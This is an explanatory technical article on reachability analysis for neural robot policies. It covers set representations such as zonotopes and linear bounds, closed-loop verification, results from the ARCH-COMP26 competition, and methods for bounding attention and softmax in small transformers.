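# Reachability analysis of transformer and diffusion policies

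## Reachable sets, robot policies and the gap between them

Reachability analysis is a way to prove that a system stays safe. An engineer computes a set that contains everything the system could do from a given range of inputs, then checks that the set contains nothing dangerous. Researchers have applied this method to systems that follow differential equations for decades, and to neural networks, including those that control robots, since the late 2010s. It works for small networks with simple designs. Many newer robots run on transformers and on diffusion or flow-matching models, and the sets computed for these models are usually too large to prove that the robot is safe.

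### Policies and safety properties

A policy is the function that turns a robot's observations into actions. Observations may be camera images, joint angles or distances to nearby objects; actions may be motor commands or a choice such as "turn left". In robots that learn, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts.

Nobody can define mathematically what it means to tidy a kitchen correctly. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) makes the same point about translation and image recognition, and explains that people use deep learning for these tasks because they have no such definition. Engineers can often define bad states, however, and a safety property is a statement that the system never enters one. For example, a safety property might be that a factory robot stays below a speed limit, or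 that a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft right whenever an intruder approaches from the left.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that measures distances with a lidar, a laser range-finder. Its policy scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the robot must not drive forward, even if every measurement is slightly off. The property holds if, for every reading within a fixed distance of the nominal one, left or right scores higher than forward.

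Even if the engineers try ten thousand readings from this range and the robot never drives forward, the property may still be false. The range contains infinitely many readings, and even the finite number that a digital computer can represent is far too large to test. A grid with ten values for each of twenty laser beams already has 10²⁰ points, and a failure may lie between them. Falsification, a deliberate search for failures, has the same limit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that falsification is good at finding bugs but guarantees nothing when it finds none. Samples can support a proof only when combined with a bound on how fast the output changes between them, and a useful bound of that kind is hard to obtain for a deep network.

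### Reachable sets and over-approximations

For a policy f and a set of inputs X, the reachable set f(X) = { f(x) : x in X } is the set of all outputs the policy produces from inputs in X. If it contains no unsafe output, the safety property holds for every input in X.

Computing this set exactly usually takes too much computation, so most methods compute an over-approximation, a simpler set R that is guaranteed to contain f(X). Suppose a robot must stay below 1.5 metres per second and its policy actually outputs speeds between 0.2 and 1.1. A computed range of 0 to 1.4 proves that the robot stays below the limit. A computed range of −3 to 6 is also a valid over-approximation, but it can't prove this, because the unsafe speeds in it may come from the policy or from the over-approximation.

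A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. Over-approximation ensures this because a set that contains every output the system can produce includes any dangerous one. If the enclosure for each layer of a network is sound, chaining them gives a sound enclosure for the whole network, which is why most methods work layer by layer. However, many proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the robot's computer rounds them. Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network verified over the reals may fail in bit-level arithmetic.

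A method is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a definite yes or no. Over-approximation alone is incomplete, because it cannot give a definite answer when there is an overlap. One remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller parts, bounds each and splits again where the bound is too loose. Verification is NP-hard even for networks whose only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so every known complete method can take time exponential in the network's size. Albarghouthi estimated in 2021 that exact constraint-solving methods could handle networks with around a hundred thousand ReLUs, which were small compared with the leading networks of the time. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) uses "complete" in a different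 sense, for a computed set that contains no unreachable points.

### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

A computer has to store an infinite set in finitely many numbers, so it encloses the set in a simple shape, and the choice of shape determines how many extra points are included. The simplest shape is the interval [l, u], which contains all numbers from l to u. A box has one interval per coordinate. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. A box records how far each coordinate ranges but not how the coordinates vary together.

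A zonotope records some of that as well. It is the set of all points

c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₘgₘ, with every εᵢ between −1 and 1,

where the vector c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to gₘ are the generators. Coordinates that share a coefficient ε rise and fall in step.

Zonotopes suit neural networks because much of a network's arithmetic consists of affine maps, which multiply a vector by a fixed matrix W and add a fixed vector b. Such a map turns the zonotope above into another one, with centre Wc + b and generators Wg₁ to Wgₘ, and adds no slack at all. Take inputs x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3, which as a zonotope is (1 + ε₁, 2 + ε₂), and the map y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ (here b is zero). Substitution gives

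(3 + ε₁ + ε₂, −1 + ε₁ − ε₂),

a diamond with corners at (5, −1), (3, 1), (1, −1) and (3, −3), and this is exactly the reachable set. Interval arithmetic gives a box instead, with y₁ from 1 to 5 and y₂ from −3 to 1. Each of the two ranges is correct, yet half of the box is unreachable. The corner (5, 1), for instance, would require x₁ = 3, because y₁ + y₂ always equals 2x₁.

Applying the map repeatedly makes this worse. Two applications give (2x₁, 2x₂), so the first coordinate lies between 0 and 4, but interval arithmetic, starting from the box, returns −2 to 6. After ten applications, the box is 32 times as wide as the true set in each direction, while the zonotope is still exact.

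Linear bounds keep the tie to the input in another form. For each output y, the method finds two linear functions of the input x that enclose it,

a·x + b ≤ y ≤ a′·x + b′ for every x in X.

The CROWN family of methods, which began with a 2018 algorithm for feedforward networks, computes such lower and upper functions layer by layer. For an affine map the two functions coincide, so the result is again exact. The final step converts the functions into numerical bounds. If each input coordinate may differ by up to r from its value in a nominal input x₀, the maximum of the upper function is a′·x₀ + b′ plus r times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a′.

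The slack in the box is called dependency loss. It arises when a calculation treats two quantities that depend on the same input as if they were independent. The simplest example is x − x, which is always 0. Albarghouthi shows that for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 1], because the intervals don't record that both come from the same x. A zonotope represents x as ½ + ½ε and −x as −½ − ½ε, with the same ε, so the sum is exactly 0.

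Products are harder to bound tightly. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x² lies between 0 and 1, but the interval rule multiplies the endpoints to get 1, −1, −1 and 1 and returns the range −1 to 1. Using a zonotope does not automatically fix this. With x = ε, the product is ε², which does not have the form of a centre plus scaled generators, so the method has to replace it with a simpler expression that encloses it, called a relaxation. Writing ½ + ½δ for ε², with a new coefficient δ, restores the correct range of 0 to 1. But δ has no connection to ε, so the enclosure also admits impossible pairs such as x = 0 with x² = 1, and any later operation that combines x and x² starts from a set that includes those pairs.

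### Open loop and closed loop

All of this concerns a single evaluation of the policy. Verifying the network alone is open-loop verification, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise and describe as the most mature part of the field. It can prove that the robot does not choose "forward" in front of an obstacle, but not that the robot never hits anything, because each action changes what the robot observes next. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy may be robust at every step and still violate safety through errors that add up over a long run.

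Closed-loop verification analyzes the network together with the physical system it controls, over time. Let s be the state of that system, π the policy and F the law of motion, and assume for simplicity that the policy observes s directly. The next state is then F(s, π(s)). The analysis starts from a set R₀ of initial states and computes sets R₁, R₂ and so on, each containing F(s, π(s)) for every s in the previous set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers. The analysis can also work backward from the unsafe states to find all the states that lead to them. Manganaris and colleagues recommend working forward to check a system from a specific set of starting states, and backward to find where safety is guaranteed in general.

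Dependency loss also occurs when a policy controls a physical system. Consider a car that brakes hard when an obstacle is near and gently when it is far. If an analysis computes the sets of positions and braking commands separately and combines them freely, it includes a car that is near the obstacle but brakes gently. It may therefore predict a crash that can't happen. Each set is computed from the previous one, so the overestimate grows, as it did with the repeated box. Manganaris and colleagues attribute much of the imprecision of early closed-loop tools to this compounding, which specialists call the wrapping effect.

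### What the policies compute

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a feedforward network as a stack of layers. Each layer applies an affine map to its input vector and then an activation function, which usually acts on one coordinate at a time. With ReLU as the activation, the network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many regions and the network is a single affine map on each. An analysis can therefore treat each layer's affine map exactly and needs to relax the activation function in only one variable.

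A transformer takes in a sequence of vectors, which may represent words, patches of an image or past sensor readings. Its characteristic operation is self-attention, in which the network computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at all positions to get scores, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and outputs the average of the values under those weights. Attention therefore multiplies quantities that both vary with the input, whereas every multiplication in a feedforward network involves a fixed number. Because the query and key come from the same input, x times x is a simple analogue of the problem. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, call this cross-nonlinearity. They also point out that the output at each position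 depends on the input at every position, so tracking all the dependencies in a long sequence takes a lot of computation.

A diffusion policy produces its action by running a network repeatedly. It starts with random noise in place of an action or, more often, an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. In each denoising step, the network takes the current observation and the noisy action or chunk and computes a correction that makes the numbers slightly less random. The policy applies the correction and passes the result to the next step, and the last step gives the final action or chunk. A flow-matching policy also turns noise into an action, using a network that computes the direction and speed of the change at each moment. Either policy may use a transformer as its network.

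In reachability analysis of a diffusion policy, the output set of one denoising step becomes the input set of the next, so over-approximation error can compound before the robot moves. The action depends on the noise as well as the observation, so the input set must cover both unless the engineers fix the noise in advance.

### The gap

Manganaris and colleagues write that verification tools often handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise-linear activations, while state-of-the-art policies increasingly rely on transformers and diffusion-based generative models. Methods that propagate sets have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. The same survey includes a diffusion policy that has steered a real four-legged robot and a flow-matching policy that has handled simulated manipulation tasks, both without a proof of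 the kind described above.

Marzari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning, where policies learn by trial and error. Most of the tools they compare accept feedforward networks or convolutional networks, a related design for images. The only entry for transformers is marked "No" for readiness on such policies. They explain that attention and softmax break the piecewise-linear assumption, and that transformers process histories of varying length, which existing abstractions capture poorly. However, neither survey runs a verifier on a transformer or diffusion policy, and the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues report use fully connected ReLU networks. The surveys are good evidence that coverage is missing, but individual attempts are needed to show how the analysis fails and how badly.

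Manganaris and colleagues cite three early papers on verifying transformers. Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers and tested it on text classifiers with at most three layers. They left out large pretrained language models such as BERT, which they judged too hard to bound tightly with the methods of the time. *Towards Formally Verifying LLMs* (Ladner, Mhadhbi and Althoff, 2025) also addresses the transformer's nonlinearity.

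The remaining work, by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, analyzes neural ordinary differential equations rather than transformers or diffusion policies. In these equations, a network gives the rate of change of a state and a solver adds up the changes over time. Flow matching works similarly, so the work is relevant, but the systems are tiny. An action chunk of sixteen commands for a seven-jointed arm, by comparison, has 112 dimensions. On a model of a damped oscillator, the fastest of four methods took 34 seconds. It took 146 seconds with one extra dimension and 441 with two, by which point the other three had reached a two-hour limit. Analyzing two seconds of motion for a pole balancing on a cart took almost 14 minutes, with a starting uncertainty of 0.0001. The group did prove a neural cruise controller safe in closed loop, which took under a second with a linear learned model of the car's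 motion and nearly 17 minutes with a nonlinear one.

Manganaris and colleagues describe transformer and diffusion policies as "often opaque to current analyzers". A policy can be opaque because its owner keeps the weights secret, for instance behind an online interface. Outsiders can then only send inputs and observe outputs, so they have to rely on testing and statistics. A policy can also be opaque when its weights are public and every operation is known, if the analysis cannot bound those operations tightly with an acceptable amount of computation. Bollig's lecture notes describe networks in this second situation as having "a rather opaque structure", even though they follow a precise sequence of instructions and are in principle open to formal proof. Reachability analysis of transformer and diffusion policies has to overcome this second kind of opacity.

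## Small feedforward controllers: where the analysis works

Reachability tools can already prove that a small feedforward controller keeps a car at a safe distance or brings a drone to the right altitude in a mathematical model of the car or drone. Much of the evidence comes from a yearly competition at the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round for neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks.

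Each benchmark consists of a trained controller, equations for the plant (the physical system under control), a set of starting states and a specification of which states the system must avoid or reach within a fixed time. For each benchmark, a tool returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

### One control cycle

A digital controller reads the state at regular intervals, for example every 0.1 seconds, and holds its command constant until the next reading. In between, the state s changes according to a differential equation ṡ = f(s, a), where ṡ is the rate of change of s and a is the command. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the procedure that the tool CORA follows in each cycle:

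1. Take a set R that contains every state the system could be in at the moment of the reading. In the first cycle this is the set of starting states.
2. Pass R through the network layer by layer to get a set A that contains every possible command.
3. Join R and A into one set of state-command pairs, keeping the coefficients they share, so that each command stays tied to the states that produce it.
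4. Pass the joined set through the plant's differential equation, with the command's rate of change set to zero. This gives one set for the end of the interval and another for all the moments within it.
5. Compare these sets with the specification. Then drop the command from the set for the end of the interval and use what remains as R in the next cycle.

The set for the moments within the interval is necessary because a car can hit an obstacle between two readings.

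Step 4 is difficult because most differential equations have no solution formula. Several tools use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial in the starting state and time plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how to find this interval, using the fact that a true solution equals its starting state plus the integral of f along its path. The tool picks a trial error interval, substitutes the polynomial with this interval into the integral, and computes the resulting error interval. If the result lies inside the trial interval, the trial interval was large enough to enclose the true solutions, and the tool can tighten it. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the trial interval and repeats the calculation.

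The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that when the plant model is in discrete time, a tool can bound the next state directly because there is no differential equation to solve.

### Bounding one neuron

In step 2, a zonotope passes through each affine map exactly, so all the slack comes from the activation functions. Suppose that the input x of a ReLU neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The zonotope relaxation replaces ReLU(x) with

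λx + μ + μδ, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) and δ is a new coefficient between −1 and 1.

For an input between −1 and 3, the slope λ is 3/4 and the offset μ is 3/8. The output therefore lies between the lines 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, at (−1, 0) and (3, 3), and the lower line touches the graph at zero. With the input written as 1 + 2ε, the output becomes

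1.125 + 1.5ε + 0.375δ,

which ranges from −0.75 to 3. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so everything below zero is slack. But the output still contains ε, so later calculations retain most of its connection to the input.

If l is at least zero, the neuron outputs x, and if u is at most zero, it outputs 0. Both cases are affine, so the analysis handles them exactly and adds no new coefficient. This exactness for inputs of fixed sign is the main advantage of a piecewise-linear network. If the input can be positive or negative, the tool can also split the neuron into two exact cases. In the example, the output is 0 for inputs from −1 to 0 and x for inputs from 0 to 3.

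But every split can double the number of sets, so a network with v neurons may need 2ᵛ of them. One navigation controller in the competition has 128 hidden neurons and could therefore need about 3 × 10³⁸. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, early closed-loop tools computed exact sets for ReLU controllers, but the number of sets grew so quickly over time that the tools had to merge them, which often caused large over-approximations.

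Several of the benchmarks use sigmoid or tanh activations, which are S-shaped curves with no linear pieces. The same kind of relaxation bounds them between two parallel lines whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. How tight the bounds are depends on the input range. For tanh between −0.1 and 0.1, the lines are only 0.0013 apart. Between −1 and 3, they are 1.72 apart, while the output itself varies by only 1.76. The lines are also nearly flat, so the result is little better than an interval. Splitting the range brings the lines closer together, but they never match the curve exactly.

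CORA can also enclose an activation with a parabola. It represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges because they allow products and powers of the coefficients. For the ReLU neuron above, the parabola (3/16)(x + 1)² gives a band 0.52 high, compared with 0.75 for the two lines.

### How the set grows over control steps

A small example shows why step 3 keeps the shared coefficients. Suppose the state s starts between −1 and 3, the controller outputs ReLU(s), and each control step subtracts half of that output from s. The true range is −1 to 1.5 after one step and −1 to 0.75 after two. With the zonotope relaxation, the computed range is −1 to 1.875 and then −1 to about 1.26, which is too large but shrinks along with the true one. If the tool instead treats the state and the output as independent intervals, it gets −2.5 to 3, then −4 to 3, and the range keeps growing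 without limit because the lower end falls by another 1.5 at every step.

Keeping the coefficients slows this growth but can't always prevent it. A larger state set gives each neuron a wider input range, which loosens the relaxation and so enlarges the set of commands and the next state set. The growth can therefore be slow for many steps and then very fast.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, measured this on an oscillator whose damping depends on its position through a steep sigmoid. They compared two analyses that differed only in the polynomial replacing the sigmoid. One used a Taylor polynomial, which matches the curve at the centre of the range, and the other used a Chebyshev polynomial, which fits the curve over the whole range. The Taylor set was 2.7 times as large as the Chebyshev set at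 step 17, 7.8 times at step 20 and about 30 times at step 21. The Taylor calculation then broke down, although none of 50,000 simulated runs violated the specification. The Chebyshev analysis completed all 100 steps and proved the specification.

The improvement for actual neural controllers was smaller. On a benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart, Xie and Alanwar could start from sets 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide with sigmoid and tanh controllers. The factor was 1.05 with a tanh cruise controller, and a ReLU controller showed no gain. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) addresses the limits of forward analysis differently, by combining it with new techniques for working backward, which improved performance in its tests.

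### The 2026 competition

Of the four tools, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines linear bound propagation for the network with Taylor models for the plant, JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses linear bounds with intervals or polytopes. Each tool's developers chose its settings, often separately for each benchmark, and all the tools ran on the same server. Sasaki and colleagues stress that the aim is to show what current tools can do, not to rank them.

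The controllers are small, each with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons, the quadrotor controller three hidden layers of 64, and the spacecraft docking controller two of 256. The table gives the outcomes for some of the tasks. A dash means the results have no entry for that tool.

| Task | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
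|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s | verified, 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 2 × 64 | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | not verified | – |
| Navigation, set-based training | 2 × 64 | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 7.6 s | verified, 33 s |

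The quadrotor has 12 state variables, which describe its position, velocity, orientation and rotation. Six of them are uncertain at the start, each by up to 0.4 in either direction. The controller must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, over five seconds (50 control steps). CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the controller does this. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of the six uncertain variables.

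In the docking task, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that decreases as it approaches its target. The plant is linear, and simulations suggest that the controller is safe. But CORA's developers report that the reachable set "explodes over time", until CORA can't prove anything. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the general failure on this task to the nonlinear speed limit.

The starting set probably contributes as well. In its worst corner, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 against a limit of 0.403, so overestimating the speed by about 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach did prove the property after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which reduced the highest starting speed to 0.198.

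In the navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The task compares two controllers that have the same architecture but were trained differently. The first was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. The second was trained with set-based training, which computes the network's output for a whole set of states and adjusts the weights accordingly. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the first controller and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. This is only one pair of networks, but it shows that the number of neurons alone does not determine how hard a controller is to verify.

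No tool was best on every problem. For one double-pendulum controller, CORA returned "unknown", while CROWN-Reach found a proof in 67 seconds with 225 pieces and JuliaReach found one in 14 minutes with 72. The tools can also prove that a system is unsafe. All three found runs that violate the specification for a double-pendulum controller that the benchmark calls "more robust" and for the airplane controller.

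Some of the proofs cover less than the original task:

- For balancing a pole on a cart, CORA's proof applies to a starting set with only 40% of the specified width in each dimension. This controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds of motion take 500 cycles, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent updates make the computed sets too large for most tools.
- In the aircraft collision-avoidance task, the pilot may respond to an instruction with any of several accelerations. The specification covers all of them, but the three tools that attempted the task assumed a fixed rule, such as always choosing the middle one.
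- immrax assumes that the controller updates its command continuously. Under that assumption the single-pendulum controller fails, whereas the other three tools proved it safe with the intended updates every 0.05 seconds.

Progress has recently been slow. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, ran five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. The verdicts barely changed for the four tools that returned in 2026. The most notable improvement was that JuliaReach cut the time for its double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and more complex plants in future rounds.

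### Using reachable sets in training and planning

The competition tools analyze a controller after training. Shen and Chou's DiffReach framework is fast enough to use during training and while a robot plans its next movements. It can analyze many starting sets in parallel on graphics processors. It is also differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in each network weight would affect the size of the reachable set.

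To achieve this speed, DiffReach mostly uses Taylor models of the form c + Az + I, where z holds the uncertain inputs and time, A is a matrix of fixed size and I is an error interval. Linear bound propagation normally gives the upper and lower bounds different slopes. DiffReach forces the slopes to be equal, so the network's output also has the form c + Az + I and can go straight into the plant calculation. Shen and Chou write that earlier tools typically convert the sets to intervals at this point and so lose track of how the command depends on the state. CROWN-Reach's developers, however, describe their link between network and plant as symbolic.

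In a test with a network that predicts the next state, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than applying CROWN to ten time steps jointly, and its sets were slightly larger. On a quadrotor model, DiffReach took about as long as immrax, which returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of the trials.

The largest test involved six linked quadrotors with a combined 72 state variables. DiffReach bounded the reachable states over 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in 0.2 seconds. On average, its position ranges were 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Simulations can miss extreme states, so the true excess is at most that large. The bounds were looser for a ten-jointed arm with 40 state variables. The computed horizontal range of its tip was 0.84, against 0.48 in simulation, and splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced it only to 0.74. The state variables describe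 the physical systems, and the trained networks that control them have two hidden layers of 64 neurons or three of 96.

Shen and Chou train networks on the usual prediction or tracking error plus a penalty proportional to log(1 + V), where V is the sum of the widths of the computed set over all dimensions and time steps. Training starts with single-step predictions and gradually moves to longer ones, because the sets would otherwise be too large at first for the weights to improve steadily. Across 1,000 random starting sets, these networks were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones but had much smaller reachable sets.

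Growth over time is still a problem. For the quadrotor controller, the median volume of the computed set was 1.9 times the simulated volume over the original horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude runs in which the computed set became infinite, which made up 42% of runs in the long test. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces along the orientation angles reduced the long-horizon median to 6.2 times and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

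Shen and Chou also used the framework on a real robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. The planner considers many sequences of movements, computes the reachable set for each and penalizes those whose sets are large or touch a forbidden region. It made about ten plans per second, or five when it also used gradients to refine the best candidate. The hardware test was a demonstration without measured success rates. The computed sets enclose a learned model's predictions for the block, so they don't cover the model's errors unless engineers add a bound on those errors. The framework also still has difficulty with contact between objects, which is central to most manipulation, because contact can change the motion abruptly.

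## Small text transformers: bounding products, softmax and normalisation

The first transformers that researchers verified were small sentence classifiers that label film or restaurant reviews as positive or negative. These classifiers contain the same operations as a transformer policy and are small enough for researchers to measure how much each operation enlarges the computed set.

A classifier turns each word into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers. The analysis usually lets one word's embedding vary within a distance ε of its original value and keeps the other words fixed. It then computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. If this bound is positive, no embedding within that distance changes the classification. The largest ε for which a tool can prove this is the certified radius. *Precise Verification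 of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) searches for it by starting at 0.01, doubling the radius until the proof fails, and then bisecting to locate the point of failure.

The distance can be the Euclidean distance (ℓ₂), the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates (ℓ₁) or the largest change in any one coordinate (ℓ∞). Radii measured in different norms are not comparable.

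### The operations in one block

Let X be a matrix with one row per word. An attention layer multiplies it by three trained matrices to get the queries Q = XW₁, the keys K = XW₂ and the values V = XW₃, and then computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√m) V,

where m is the number of coordinates in a query. Each entry of QKᵀ/√m is the score of one position for another, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights. Most transformers run several such calculations, or heads, side by side.

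The block then adds its input to the result and normalises the sum. It passes each position through a small ReLU network, then adds and normalises again. A classifier applies several blocks in a row, pools the last one's output into a single vector, and computes the class scores from that vector. With linear bounds, the losses in each block are as follows.

| Operation | What the bounds lose |
|---|---|
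| Queries, keys and values | Nothing, because the maps are affine |
| Scores | An error in each product of a query coordinate and a key coordinate |
| Softmax | An error from the curved function and, in some tools, the fact that the weights sum to 1 |
| Weighted average of the values | An error in each product of a weight and a value |
| Adding the block's input | Nothing, if both terms remain functions of the same input |
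| Normalisation | An error that can become huge when the computed spread is close to zero |
| ReLU network | An error in each neuron whose input can have either sign |

Only the last of these errors occurs in a feedforward ReLU controller. In attention, the queries and keys both depend on the input X, so each score is quadratic in X.

When only one word varies, the first block is fairly easy to bound because the other words' queries and keys are constant. In a 32-word sentence, each head computes 1,024 attention scores, and only the changed word's score with itself is a dot product of two varying vectors. The first attention layer then mixes the changed word into every position, so from the second block on, both vectors vary in all 1,024 scores.

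### Bounding a product

Let x be a coordinate of a query, between a and b, and let y be a coordinate of a key, between c and d. None of the differences x − a, b − x, y − c and d − y is ever negative, so multiplying one of the first two by one of the last two gives at least zero. Expanding these products yields two upper and two lower bounds:

- xy ≤ dx + ay − ad, from (x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0
- xy ≤ cx + by − bc, from (b − x)(y − c) ≥ 0
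- xy ≥ cx + ay − ac, from (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0
- xy ≥ dx + by − bd, from (b − x)(d − y) ≥ 0

Each right-hand side is a plane over the box of possible pairs (x, y). It is linear in x and y, so a tool can replace them with the linear bounds it already has and get a linear function of the network's input. Shi and colleagues use the first upper and the first lower plane. They proved that no other upper or lower plane has a smaller average error over the box, although the second plane of each kind has the same error.

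When x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the two upper planes for the product xy are x − y + 1 and −x + y + 1. At x = 1 and y = −1 the product is −1, but the first plane is at 3, which is 4 too high. The second plane is exact there and is 4 too high at the opposite corner. The smaller of the two is never more than 1 above the product, and it reaches that error only at x = y = 0.

The error of each plane is one of the products above. For the first upper plane it is (x − a)(d − y), which can be as large as the width of x's range times the width of y's range and averages a quarter of that. Halving both ranges therefore cuts the error to a quarter, whereas for a ReLU neuron, halving the input range around zero only halves the error. Attention therefore adds relatively little error for very small perturbations but much more as the sets grow. If one block doubles the ranges, the error of the planes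 in the next block quadruples. The errors also add up within a score. With 64 coordinates in each query and key, all with ranges of width w, the errors can sum to 64w², or 8w² after the division by √64.

The planes also ignore any dependency between the two factors. For x times x, both lower planes equal −1 at x = 0, where the true product is 0.

### Softmax

The softmax weight of the first of n scores is

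p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Shi and colleagues bound softmax in stages. They bound each exponential with a chord above and a tangent below, then add up the bounds. They bound the reciprocal of the sum in the same way and multiply it by the numerator, using the same planes as for other products. Because they divide by the sum, its lower bound must stay above zero. The tangent to the exponential at a point t is positive only to the right of t − 1, so t must be less than one unit above the lower end of the score's range. When the range is wide, such a tangent lies far below the upper part of the curve. The final multiplication adds another error, because it treats the numerator as independent of a sum that includes it.

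Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(s₁) gives an equivalent formula,

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(sₙ − s₁)),

which needs no multiplication. It also contains only differences between scores, so anything that two scores have in common can cancel. The verifier DeepT, which Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, introduced, works with this form.

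Suppose two scores each lie between −1 and 1. Their difference lies between −2 and 2, so each softmax weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Each range is exact on its own, but together they also allow both weights to be 0.88, or both to be 0.12, although the weights always sum to 1. If both positions have the value 10, attention returns exactly 10 whatever the scores are, but with separate ranges for the weights, the computed output ranges from 2.4 to 17.6. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, credit Bonaert and colleagues with recognising the benefit of enforcing the sum explicitly, which the earlier verifier did not do. The sum is a linear equation, so it is easy to include in a linear or zonotope analysis.

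Wei and colleagues tightened the bounds on the individual weights. Earlier tools replaced each stage of the calculation with a straight line, so the errors accumulated. Wei's group derived bounds for the whole function, with a convex function below each weight and a concave function above it. Tangents to the convex function never rise above it and tangents to the concave function never fall below it, so a tool that needs linear bounds can take a tangent to each bound at the end and remain sound.

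The curves can be constructed in two ways. One keeps the reciprocal of a sum of exponentials. The other writes the weight as p₁ = exp(r), where r is minus the logarithm of that sum. Since r is a concave function of the scores, replacing the outer exponential with the chord between its end values gives a concave upper bound. In the example with two scores, the true weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal. At that point, the older linear method gives an upper bound of 0.91, which is looser than the constant bound of 0.88. The reciprocal construction gives 0.79 and the logarithmic one 0.67.

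How much this helps depends on the network. Wei and colleagues tested three attention networks that recognise handwritten digits, using 500 images. For the medium-sized network, with pixel changes of up to 5 grey levels out of 256, the share of images with a proof rose from 30% to 72%. For a transformer trained on film reviews, the share rose only from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest radius they tried, and did not change at the two smallest. No single method was always best. On the digits, the four methods together solved 2,628 of 4,500 cases, while the best one alone solved 2,572.

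*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) establishes the exact limit of this approach. It considers an average of fixed numbers, weighted by a softmax whose scores can each vary freely within their own interval. If the other scores stay fixed, raising one score always moves the average in the same direction, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. That leaves 2ⁿ combinations for n scores. But the average is lowest when the positions with the smallest numbers get their highest scores and the rest get their lowest, so it is enough to sort the numbers and try every cut-off. This gives n + 1 candidates, or 129 for 128 scores. The smallest result is the exact minimum, so no method that starts from the same separate intervals can give a tighter bound.

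This method raised the share of certified images from 20% to 78% in a test on telling handwritten zeros from ones, with images divided into 16 patches and pixel changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share rose from 5.6% to 14% for a full block with a ReLU network after the attention layer, trained on pictures of clothing and tested at a pixel change of 0.02. In an artificial test with 600 cases for each number of scores, neither this method nor the bound from Wei and colleagues certified any case with 32 or more scores.

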